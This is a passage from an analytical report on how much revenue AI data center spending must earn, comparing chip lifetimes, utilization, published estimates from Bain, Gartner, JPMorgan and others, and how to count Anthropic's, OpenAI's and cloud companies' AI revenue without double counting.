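The pairs of assumptions in the September rows are inferred, since EconoTimes gives only the two ends of the range. If buildings last 20 years, the pairs match both ends to the nearest $10 billion. With a 30-year life the top would be $6.78 trillion, so Van Nieuwerburgh probably also assumes a life of about 20 years.

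Changing both assumptions, to a 33% margin and a three-year equipment life, would raise the October requirement to about $8.6 trillion.

The number of gigawatts is less certain than the revenue each one needs. The September draft started from 509 gigawatts of planned projects and assumed that owners would complete only 183 of them in time. *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein 2026) argues that even the reduced amount is a scenario, because a forecast would also have to allow for prices, bottlenecks and politics, and attach probabilities to several outcomes. Greenstein thinks firms could plausibly build only half as much. Required revenue would then fall to about $1.8 trillion, but the target for each campus that opened would stay the same.

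### How long the chips earn money

Equipment life is the other assumption that can move the total by trillions. For the one-gigawatt campus, at a 10% hurdle rate and a 50% margin, it works out like this:

| Equipment life | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $25.6 billion |
| 4 years | $20.7 billion |
| 5 years | $17.8 billion |
| 6 years | $15.9 billion |
| 7 years | $14.6 billion |

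If the asset lasts one year longer than expected, the owner saves $1.3 billion a year, and if it lasts one year less, the owner pays $1.9 billion more a year. In Epoch AI's model, yearly costs also rise as the asset's life shortens, from $7 billion for a seven-year life to $13 billion for a three-year life.

The calculation needs the chips' economic life, the time during which they earn more than they cost to run. Companies publish an accounting life, which can differ from the economic life and varies between companies. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half. The Goldman Sachs analysis of AI spending gives four to six years as the usual estimate for AI chips.

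Depreciating chips over more years raises reported profit without bringing in any cash. The owner of $100 billion of chips records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year over six years, or $33.3 billion over three. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that if chips lose their value faster than companies depreciate them, companies will report inflated profits for a while, and share prices could fall abruptly once they recognize the loss.

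There are good reasons to expect AI hardware to have a short life. Nvidia now aims to release a new chip design every year, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that heat may make chips fail sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that AI hardware is riskier collateral for loans than aircraft, because it loses value faster and depends on how AI models develop.

A working chip can also become uneconomic if the site has no spare electricity. Suppose an old rack earns $2 million a year after running costs, and a new one using the same power would earn $5 million, with a capital charge of about $1.1 million a year. Replacing the old rack leaves the owner about $1.9 million a year better off, even if the old one could have run for another three years. An owner with spare power would keep both.

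Carpinelli and colleagues point out, however, that owners can move older chips to less demanding work instead of scrapping them. Rental prices partly support both views. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting servers with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, by up to 44%. Five months later CoreWeave told investors that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original. CoreWeave has an interest in long chip lives, but the customer had none and could have chosen newer chips.

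The renewal is weak evidence about the 2030s, because owners can rent out almost any working chip during a shortage. Resale prices would be better evidence, since the buyer of a used chip pays for all its remaining years, but owners of large fleets seldom publish them. For now, a chip life of five or six years is a reasonable central assumption. Three years is better as a stress test than as a forecast, unless power stays so scarce that owners regularly throw out working machines.

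Even if the chips last six years, their rent will probably fall as better ones arrive. The formula does not account for this because it assumes level payments. If revenue from the one-gigawatt campus's equipment falls by 20% a year, the campus needs about $23 billion of revenue in the first year and $9.5 billion in the sixth to earn 10% overall, instead of $16 billion in both. An owner that took in $16 billion in the first year would appear to be on target but would be well behind.

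Owners must also keep replacing equipment after construction stops. Equipping 188 gigawatts with hardware that lasts six years would cost about $880 billion a year at 2025 prices, more than the five largest companies plan to spend on everything in 2026. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this the better-founded worry about short chip lives. The chips may well earn back their cost, but the owners must keep spending so much on new ones that little cash remains for shareholders.

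### Utilization

The one-gigawatt campus needs about $16 billion in revenue per year however much of its time is sold, but the owner has to charge a higher price when it sells less. Across 5,850 racks, the requirement is $2.7 million per rack per year. If the owner sells only 70% of the available time, it must charge a rate that would bring in $3.9 million from a rack rented all year.

The correction for idle time belongs in the price per hour, not in the $16 billion, because the capital charge and most running costs already cover the whole year. Analysts sometimes divide the $16 billion by 70% and report a requirement of $23 billion, which treats idle time as an extra cost. The price per hour is used later to work out how many AI agents a given revenue would support.

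Published utilization rates can measure different things. Epoch AI's 71% is the equipment's average power draw as a share of its maximum, used to estimate the electricity bill. A rack under a take-or-pay commitment may draw little power and still bring in full rent, so the share of time sold is the relevant rate for calculating revenue. The share that customers use is a better guide to whether the revenue will last, since a developer with idle racks is unlikely to renew.

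Idle time costs more when it comes from a data center opening late. The formula assumes that revenue starts as soon as the owner has paid. If the campus is finished and equipped but waits a year for its grid connection, investors are owed 10% more and the chips have one less year to earn it. The required revenue then rises from $15.9 billion to $19.7 billion a year for the remaining five years of the equipment's life.

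### Why payback looks quick today

Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that AI data centers earn back their cost in about a year. Their example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that costs $4.5 million, including its share of land, buildings, power and cooling. Large cloud providers quoted rents of $6.6–10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running costs were about $0.2 million a year. If customers rented the rack all year, it would pay for itself in five to nine months, so "about a year" allows for some unsold time.

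Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate for a 200-megawatt site is higher, at $7.0 million per rack, partly because the site uses a newer model. At the same rents, that rack would pay for itself in nine to 13 months, or in 19 months if the owner sold only 70% of its time at the lowest rent. These payback times are all much shorter than the required revenue implies. A campus that takes in exactly the required $16 billion a year has $8 billion left after running costs, so it needs more than five years to recover its $41 billion.

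The two results are compatible because quoted rents are far above the required revenue. A rack must bring in $2.7 million a year at a 50% margin, or about $1.6 million if the owner only rents out the machine. The lowest quoted rent, $6.6 million, could fall by almost 60% and a fully rented rack would still bring in $2.7 million.

Quoted rents overstate what owners collect, though. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that cloud companies publish prices for pay-as-you-go customers but negotiate separate contracts with large buyers that commit to minimum spending. The biggest developers rent most of their computing under such contracts. Anthropic's long contracts, for example, cost it less than the short-term capacity it bought in the third quarter.

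The bigger problem is that today's rents reflect a market in which customers compete for too few chips, so an investor can't use them to predict what customers will pay when many times more chips are available. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that "Today's shortage can support attractive pricing", but that it doesn't show what prices will be once the projects now under construction open. If the owners of all 188 gigawatts charged today's quoted rents, their customers would have to pay $7.3–11.1 trillion a year, two to three times Van Nieuwerburgh's requirement.

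The return therefore depends heavily on the date of purchase. Suppose rents start at $6.6 million a year and then halve every year as new capacity opens. An owner who installs a $7.0 million rack now gets six years of rent worth about $10 million today, after running costs and at a 10% hurdle rate. An owner who installs the same kind of rack two years later, at the same price, gets rent worth only about $2 million at that point and loses most of its money. A newer rack model would earn more, but it would have to earn several times as much to break even.

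## Why published estimates differ by trillions of dollars

Published estimates of the revenue that AI spending must earn range from $650 billion to $8.5 trillion. Much of the difference arises because analysts measure different things. Some estimates give revenue per year, one gives revenue over the whole life of the assets, and one adds up revenue through 2030. The estimates also cover different regions and count different companies' sales.

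### One year's spending, doubled

The simplest rule comes from the venture investor David Cahn, who has published a new figure every year since 2023. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) starts with the annualized data center sales he expects Nvidia to make in the fourth quarter. He doubles them to include buildings, power and other equipment, then doubles them again because he assumes a 50% margin for the cloud and AI product companies between Nvidia and the customer. The result is $1.5 trillion, which implies Nvidia sales of about $375 billion a year. Doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect large cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026 also gives $1.5 trillion.

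The first doubling looks about right. If Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment, as Lee and Greenbaum assume, its sales of $375 billion imply $500 billion of equipment. Adding buildings and power supply in the same proportions as Van Nieuwerburgh's site brings the total to $732 billion, about twice Nvidia's sales. Cahn expects the Nvidia method to underestimate spending in future, though, because it misses the growing number of chips from other makers and the rising price of memory.

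Cahn describes the $1.5 trillion as the lifetime revenue that a single year's spending must earn from end customers. Readers can easily mistake it for a yearly target, especially because the same post mentions Anthropic's run-rate, a yearly figure. Spread evenly over six years, $1.5 trillion is $250 billion a year.

Cahn's earlier figures were $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Each covers a different year's purchases, so the rise to $1.5 trillion reflects faster spending, not a correction of the first estimate. The four figures add up to $3.1 trillion, which Cahn rounds to $3 trillion for everything since the launch of ChatGPT. He acknowledges that a precise total would use sales over the last twelve months instead of run-rates, so his total is probably somewhat high.

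The main thing the rule leaves out is a return for investors. If running costs take half of the revenue, the other half only repays the purchase price.

### A fixed ratio of spending to revenue

Bain, a consulting firm, calculates the required revenue from yearly spending. It expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending is about 25% of the industry's revenue, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). Dividing $1.5 trillion by 25% gives $6 trillion in revenue a year. The spending includes upgrades to existing chips, memory and networking, as well as new data centers.

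The 25% ratio is based on cloud companies' usual practice. Bain considers it ambitious but reasonable, according to 金融界's *贝恩最新研究* (2026). A ratio of 20% would raise the required revenue to $7.5 trillion, and 30% would lower it to $5 trillion.

Bain also applies the cloud companies' ratio to the whole AI market and compares the result with what consumers and businesses will pay for AI products. But cloud companies sell much of their computing to other businesses, which resell it inside their own products. If the ratio is right for cloud companies, end customers would have to pay more than $6 trillion, because the businesses that resell the computing need a share too.

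Bain expects existing kinds of products to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year by 2031 and hopes that new uses of AI will supply the rest. It reports a shortfall of $4.2 trillion, which assumes the top of that range. The shortfall would be $4.8 trillion at the bottom of the range.

A year earlier, Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) used the same method to calculate that $500 billion of yearly spending would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. The required revenue has since tripled because the spending figure tripled and the ratio between them stayed the same.

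Part of that increase may come from a change of region. The 2025 article's summary ties the $500 billion to 100 gigawatts of new demand in the United States, while the accompanying press release, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025), describes a worldwide need of 200 gigawatts. Five years of spending at $500 billion a year comes to $25 billion per gigawatt for the US total, or $12.5 billion for the world total. In Bain's 2026 model, owners spend $5–6.5 trillion on nearly 150 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, or $33–43 billion per gigawatt. The US figure of $25 billion is much closer to that range, though still lower, so the 2025 spending probably covered only the United States. The claim that the requirement tripled in a year may therefore compare a US figure with a worldwide one.

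### A running total through 2030

Gartner (2026), a research firm, calculates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, quotes Gartner's spending forecast of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that spending including 2025 totals $7.5 trillion and approaches $2 trillion a year by 2030.

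Gartner's target of $8.5 trillion of revenue for $7.5 trillion of spending looks easier than Cahn's two dollars for one because it includes only what the assets must earn by 2030. Owners will buy much of the equipment shortly before then, so it will have years of earning left.

The loan formula gives a similar total. The table below uses an invented spending path that fits Gartner's totals, with its 12% return. The other assumptions, including a 50% margin, come from the one-gigawatt example. Under these assumptions, each dollar of assets needs about 42 cents of revenue a year.

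| Year | Spending | Total spent since 2025 | Required revenue that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.15 trillion | $2.65 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.35 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.6 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.9 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

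The last column adds up to about $9.1 trillion. If each year's purchases start earning halfway through the year, the sum falls to $7.5 trillion. Gartner's figure lies between the two, so it looks like a total of yearly requirements through 2030. On these assumptions, the requirement for 2030 alone is about $3.1 trillion, more than a third of the total.

Gartner expects these data centers to generate no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer spending on AI over the same period. Their owners will receive less than that. Gartner predicts that companies with significant infrastructure will earn less than half of AI revenue, with the rest going to firms that rent their computing. If those firms paid 58 cents of every dollar of revenue for computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, the owners would collect at most about $2.8 trillion from their own AI sales and rent combined.

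Hong reports a less favorable split from the same research, with no more than 30% of $4.4 trillion in AI revenue counting toward the underlying investment. That is at most about $1.3 trillion. Hong gives no starting year for the $4.4 trillion, so this estimate cannot safely replace the $3.6 trillion.

Gartner forecasts a revenue shortfall of $4.9 trillion over several years, while Bain forecasts one of $4.2 trillion in 2031 alone. Bain is therefore much more pessimistic about the shortfall in a typical year. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, calls their conclusions very similar, while noting that they do not cover quite the same ground.

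### A return with no money for new chips

The lowest estimate comes from the bank JPMorgan. In a November 2025 report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10% return*, the bank estimated that a 10% return on its modeled AI investments through 2030 would require about $650 billion of "annual revenue into perpetuity." *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns* puts those investments at more than $5 trillion worldwide over five years.

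That revenue, $650 billion a year, is too low to pay for replacing the chips. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion. The same $5 trillion would buy about 122 campuses like the one-gigawatt example. Running them would cost about $1.2 billion a year each, or $146 billion in total, which uses nearly all of the remainder. Replacing worn-out equipment and buildings would cost roughly another $650 billion a year.

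The loan formula gives $1.1 trillion a year for owners that only rent out machines and $1.9 trillion for companies that sell finished AI services at a 50% margin. JPMorgan's figure might work for an asset that lasts forever, such as land, but most of the chips that owners buy by 2030 will have worn out or become uneconomic by the late 2030s.

The figure has also lost some of its context in later use. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized*, published in January 2026, describes it as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments", but the original covered five years of future spending. A reader could easily compare the $650 billion with the $533 billion of yearly capital spending mentioned in the same article and conclude that the industry must earn only slightly more than it spends in a year.

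Estrada (2026) reports in *What bubble?* that JPMorgan has since raised its spending estimate through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the bank kept its method, its revenue figure would rise from $650 billion to about $700 billion. Estrada also gives JPMorgan's forecast that large cloud companies' capital spending will be $650 billion in 2026. That forecast is unrelated to the revenue figure, so an analyst who finds "$650 billion" in a search result needs to check which one it is.

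### The estimates on a common measure

The table lists the estimates by date, along with the Columbia model from the previous section.

| Estimate | Rule | Region | Required revenue | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2025 | Yearly spending divided by 25% | Probably the United States | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | The AI computing market |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | 10% return on investments through 2030, without replacement | World | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | AI sales in general |
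| Cahn, July 2026 | One year's data center spending, doubled | Worldwide spending by large cloud companies | $1.5 trillion over the assets' life | End customers |
| Bain, September 2026 | Yearly spending divided by 25% | World | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | The whole AI market |
| Columbia model, October 2026 | Loan formula at a 10% return and 50% margin | United States | $3.55 trillion a year once capacity matures | AI sales in general |
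| Gartner, October 2026 | Spending, financing costs and a 12% return | World | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | Data center owners |

One way to compare some of these rules is to assume that owners spend the same amount every year, just enough to replace what wears out, and calculate the yearly revenue owners need under each rule for each dollar of that spending.

Cahn's rule gives 2, because the lifetime and yearly requirements are equal when spending is level.

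In the one-gigawatt example, the $28 billion of equipment lasts six years, so replacing it costs an average of $4.7 billion a year. The $13 billion of buildings and power supply lasts 20 years, which adds $0.65 billion a year. Keeping the campus going therefore takes $5.3 billion of spending a year. The campus needs $15.9 billion of revenue a year, or $3 for each dollar of that spending. The same ratio in the Columbia model is about 3.1.

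Bain's ratio gives 4, because 1 divided by 25% is 4.

| Rule | Yearly revenue per dollar of steady spending | Revenue if spending stays at $1.5 trillion a year | Assumptions that produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn | 2 | $3.0 trillion | 50% margin, no return |
| One-gigawatt example | 3 | $4.5 trillion | 50% margin, 10% return |
| Bain | 4 | $6.0 trillion | 50% margin and 19% return, or 37% margin and 10% return |

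With identical spending, the choice of rule changes the answer by $3 trillion a year. The 10% return accounts for the whole difference between Cahn's rule and the one-gigawatt example. The difference between the example and Bain's ratio could come from a higher return, a lower margin or both, and Bain's method does not separate them. A 37% margin is plausible for companies that spend heavily on research and sales, so Bain's ratio of 4 is not unreasonable, but an analyst who uses it accepts unstated assumptions about return and margin.

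The revenue needed also depends on how many companies lie between the data center and the customer. An owner that only rents out machines, at an 87% margin, needs about 1.7 dollars of rent per dollar of steady spending. In the law firm example, end customers must pay 6.7 dollars per dollar of capital, or 3.3 if they buy directly from the model developer. In most of the published estimates, the assumed number of companies is unclear.

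Three estimates do not fit the measure:

- **Gartner's $8.5 trillion** covers a period in which yearly spending roughly quadruples, and it stops at a date when most of the assets still have years to run. Gartner's release gives no useful life or margin, so the $3.1 trillion worked out above for 2030 depends on assumptions that may not be Gartner's.
- **JPMorgan's $650 billion** includes no spending after 2030, so there is no steady yearly amount to divide it by.
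- **Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion** is a forecast of spending between 2026 and 2031, with no revenue target attached. It can supply the spending for any of the three rules. Its figure for 2031, $1.6 trillion, would need $3.2 trillion, $4.8 trillion or $6.4 trillion of yearly revenue if spending then stayed level.

For most purposes 3 is the best starting point, because its assumptions are visible and an analyst can change them one at a time. Cahn's 2 is a useful minimum, since hardly anyone would build data centers for no return.

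### When spending speeds up or slows down

A ratio such as Bain's calculates the required revenue from this year's spending, but what owners owe their investors depends on everything they have bought over many years. The two amounts move together only when spending is steady.

Suppose owners have spent $1.5 trillion a year for long enough that every purchase replaces something worn out, and then cut their spending.

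| Spending in the next year | Required revenue by Bain's ratio | Required revenue by the loan formula |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $6.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| $750 billion | $3.0 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| Nothing | $0 | $3.8 trillion |

Halving spending immediately halves the required revenue under the ratio, but it lowers the requirement in the loan formula by only about 7%, because the owners still have to pay for five earlier years of equipment and 19 years of buildings. A slowdown in spending would probably come when revenue was disappointing, so the ratio would show the shortfall shrinking just as investors became less likely to get their money back.

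When spending is growing, dividing a year's capital spending by 25% overstates the revenue needed that year. Bain expects the five largest companies to spend $780 billion in 2026, which gives a requirement of $3.1 trillion for this year, although many of the data centers haven't opened yet.

The same problem affects the 2031 figure. Suppose owners are still expanding capacity by 20% a year in 2031, and their $1.5 trillion pays for both expansion and replacement. The assumptions of the one-gigawatt example give a requirement of only $2.6 trillion that year, because much of the money has gone into new assets that will earn most of their revenue later. If capacity has stopped growing, the requirement is $4.5 trillion. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore a demanding target for a market that has matured by 2031, and much too high for one still expanding quickly.

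Current spending is far from steady. When companies only replace what wears out, capital spending roughly equals depreciation. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the ratio of capital spending to depreciation has passed its peaks in earlier investment cycles, including the dot-com boom. The five companies the report tracks spent $1.1 trillion over the past five years, and analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030.

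Much of each year's spending only replaces capital that has lost value. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* estimates that if chips earn most of their money in their first three years, only about $215 billion of a projected $650 billion in 2026 spending adds to the companies' capital. The other $435 billion offsets the declining value of what they already own. Replacement takes more than four-fifths of spending if chips have a two-year life, and more than two-fifths even if they have a seven-year life.

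An owner who replaces an old rack can pay for the new one if existing customers keep paying what they pay now, but an owner who adds a rack has to find new sales. Applying one ratio to total spending does not separate the two kinds of spending. Short chip lives increase the total revenue the industry must earn, but they also mean that a smaller share of each year's spending depends on new sales.

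A safer method is to add up the charges on all the assets that owners are still paying for. S&P Global's figure for the past five years plus about $800 billion for 2026 puts the five companies' purchases at roughly $1.9 trillion. If all of these assets were in service, with the same mix of equipment and buildings as the one-gigawatt campus, they would need about $740 billion of revenue in 2026 at a 10% return and a 50% margin. That is less than a quarter of what Bain's ratio gives for the same year. It is still too high for AI alone, because the $1.9 trillion includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and other things the companies would have bought anyway.

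## Measuring what AI earns now without counting it twice

The assets that the five largest companies have bought would need to bring in about $740 billion of revenue in 2026. Judging that target requires knowing how much customers already pay for AI, but no company publishes that total. The two biggest model developers count their sales differently, and the large cloud companies combine AI revenue with revenue from everything else they rent out.

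Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results to accounts that had previously ended in June. OpenAI's figures come from press reports, mainly The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

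| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $2.46 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

### Why OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 29 that OpenAI's run-rate was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The reported figure fell because of how partner sales were counted, not because OpenAI's sales had fallen. The higher figure, which OpenAI had given investors so that they could compare it with Anthropic, counted partner sales in full.

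In a partner sale, a customer buys a developer's model through a cloud company. If the customer pays $100, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share as revenue. Both methods follow US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and delivers the product.

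The choice between gross and net reporting changes the developer's revenue and margin but not its profit. Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100 and the developer has other costs of $60. The developer makes $20 either way, which is 20% of revenue under gross reporting and 25% under net reporting. An analyst who applies a margin from one company's accounts to another's revenue should check that both use the same method.

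The $20 billion gap also isn't enough to calculate OpenAI's partner sales without knowing OpenAI's share of them. If that share were 20%, customers would be spending $25 billion a year through partners, of which $5 billion is already in the $50 billion. At a 50% share, they would be spending $40 billion.

The $70 billion figure is closer to what customers spend on OpenAI's models, because they pay the full price, as long as the analyst leaves out the cloud company's sales of the same models. The $50 billion figure is better for judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because OpenAI doesn't receive the rest.

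### Run-rate against booked revenue

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion annualizes to $40 billion, well below its September run-rate of $50 billion. The two figures are compatible if sales were rising quickly. A $50 billion run-rate means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August. Steady growth of about 27% a month would give roughly $2.6 billion in July and $3.3 billion in August.

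The run-rate then stayed at about $50 billion through November, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Growth that fast rarely stops within a month, so some of the gap may exist because the run-rate and the booked figure include different things.

Anthropic says it calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Most of its revenue comes from usage, so one busy month can change the run rate a lot. By Ehsan's calculation, it rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. Anthropic warns that holidays can distort the number, and that it may include fees from customers the company later finds breaking its rules.

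Which developer looks bigger depends on these choices. At the end of September, with partner sales counted in full, the two run-rates were almost equal, at about $71 billion and $70 billion. But Anthropic booked 70% more revenue than OpenAI over the third quarter. The safest comparison is booked revenue over the same period, adjusted for partner sales.

### Whether the developers cover their costs

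In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Cape Fear Advisors takes these figures from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $2.10 per dollar by its own adjusted measure, which may leave out some of the costs in the 2025 figure.

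Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, or about $1.03 for each dollar of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, but the accounts for the same six months show an operating loss of $693 million.

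Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to either question. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reports of an $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting adjustment. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss as the value of those shares rose.

Money from investors should also be left out of revenue. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic sold the 825 million shares it had planned at $83 each, it raised about $68 billion, nearly enough to cover the $70.7 billion it owes in the year from September 2026.

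### What the cloud companies report

Amazon's cloud business had third-quarter revenue of $45.98 billion, up 39% from a year earlier. Google's cloud revenue grew 103% from $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which implies about $31 billion. Both figures include ordinary storage and computing, so neither measures AI revenue alone. Ehsan notes that Amazon doesn't say how much of its growth came from Anthropic.

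An analyst can roughly estimate AI revenue by assuming how fast these businesses would have grown without AI. At 15% a year, Amazon's quarterly revenue would have reached $38 billion and Google's $17.5 billion. Their actual combined revenue was about $21 billion higher, or $85 billion at an annual rate. This method misses AI sales that were already in last year's revenue. It also includes the rent that developers pay these businesses, so adding the result to the developers' own sales would count that money twice.

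Microsoft has sometimes reported a separate AI figure, such as a run-rate of $13 billion in January 2025, without splitting out what OpenAI paid. Those payments were large in 2025, when Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and nearly half of its $34 billion of total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On those figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it collected from all its customers, so adding the two companies' AI sales for that year would give more than twice what customers spent with OpenAI.

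Specialist GPU clouds add another layer of possible double counting. CoreWeave had revenue of about $5.1 billion in 2025, and its IPO filing showed that Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. If Microsoft uses rented CoreWeave chips to serve OpenAI, a customer's payment to OpenAI can contribute to revenue at all three companies.

As with Alphabet's shareholdings, the analyst should leave out Amazon's second-quarter pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, which came mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

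### Keeping only end-customer spending

To avoid double counting, an analyst can count only sales to buyers who use the AI themselves instead of reselling it. In the example below, the sales are invented, and the developer pays 58 cents of each dollar of revenue for computing.

| Transaction | End customer pays | Application seller reports | Developer reports | Cloud company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
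| A bank buys from the developer | $100 | – | $100 | $58 |
| A retailer buys the developer's model through the cloud company, which keeps $20 | $100 | – | $100 | $78 |
| A hospital buys from an application seller | $100 | $100 | $50 | $29 |
| A manufacturer rents chips for its own models | $100 | – | – | $100 |
| The cloud company invests $50 in the developer, which spends it on computing | $0 | – | – | $50 |
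| **Total** | **$400** | **$100** | **$250** | **$315** |

The three companies report $665 between them, although customers spent only $400. The reported total also depends on accounting methods. If the cloud company recorded the retailer's full $100 and the developer recorded only its $80 share, the companies would report $725 for the same $400 of customer spending.

The same method gives a rough total of $150 billion a year for late 2026. Customers are paying Anthropic at a rate of $81 billion a year, with partner sales counted in full. OpenAI's comparable figure is about $70 billion, assuming its partner sales, like its own run-rate, have been flat since September.

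The remainder is harder to measure. It includes sales by Google and other developers, AI products that Microsoft and others sell under their own names, chips that businesses rent for their own models, and the markup that application sellers add. A guess of $50 billion for these brings the total to about $200 billion a year, so any conclusion should be tested against a higher and a lower total. The total does not separately count the rent that developers pay to cloud companies.

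### Revenue that is hard to see

Companies can earn money from AI without selling an AI product. Meta's executives have the most reason to argue that this money should count, because nearly all the company's revenue comes from advertising. In July 2025 they told investors that a new AI model for choosing ads had raised conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

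If advertisers paid in proportion, a 4% gain on nearly $200 billion of yearly advertising would be worth about $8 billion. At the one-gigawatt example's rates, investors need about $27 billion a year from Meta's 2026 capital spending, before running costs, so one such gain would cover less than a third of it. A similar gain every year for five years would be worth about $43 billion a year by the end, so this source still matters.

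The best way to estimate the gain is an experiment. The company keeps a random group of users on the old system, compares what advertisers spend on that group with what they spend on other users, and applies the difference to its total sales. Large advertising companies run tests like this routinely but publish few results. Even a good test measures only one company's gain, and if advertisers moved the money from a rival, the technology industry as a whole has earned nothing extra.

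Internal savings raise a similar problem. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that an AI coding assistant had saved the company the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work on software upgrades. At an assumed $200,000 per developer per year, that is a one-time saving of $900 million. Amazon gains cash from it only if it employed fewer developers than it otherwise would have, or had them use the time to build something that earned money.

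Analysts can also account for internal use by dividing up the required revenue. If a fifth of the one-gigawatt campus serves its owner's advertising and engineers, AI customers need to provide only about $12.7 billion of the $15.9 billion required, and the owner's advertising gains and savings must be worth the other $3.2 billion. This keeps internal benefits out of the sales figures and shows how large they would need to be.

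### How much of the order backlog comes from developers

An order backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the seller has not yet earned. Cloud companies often cite it as evidence that demand will keep up with their spending. Much of it comes from a few model developers:

- **Microsoft** had a backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025, with about 45% from OpenAI. The total had grown 110% in a year, but the part that did not come from OpenAI had grown only 28%.
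- **Oracle's** backlog jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August 2025. The reported $300 billion contract with OpenAI would explain nearly all of the increase.
- **CoreWeave** had $55.6 billion in September 2025. Its contracts with OpenAI and Meta, worth up to $36.6 billion at signing, were equal to about two-thirds of that.

Anthropic must pay at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent it computing capacity and also resell its models, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

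The value of a contract with a developer depends on the developer's own sales. In June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for future purchases equal to only about 4% of what Anthropic has promised those three suppliers. Its best evidence of demand is spending that customers were not obliged to make. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Rijo also lists about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. But many customers remain free to reduce their spending.

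It is therefore sensible to split a backlog before using it. If OpenAI eventually paid only 60% of what it had promised, Microsoft's backlog would fall from $625 billion to a little over $510 billion. Adding different companies' backlogs together could also count the same spending twice, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI and CoreWeave's contract with Microsoft may pay for the same chips.

### How fast revenue has to grow

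The yearly growth needed to reach a target is:

g = (target / now)^(1/years) − 1

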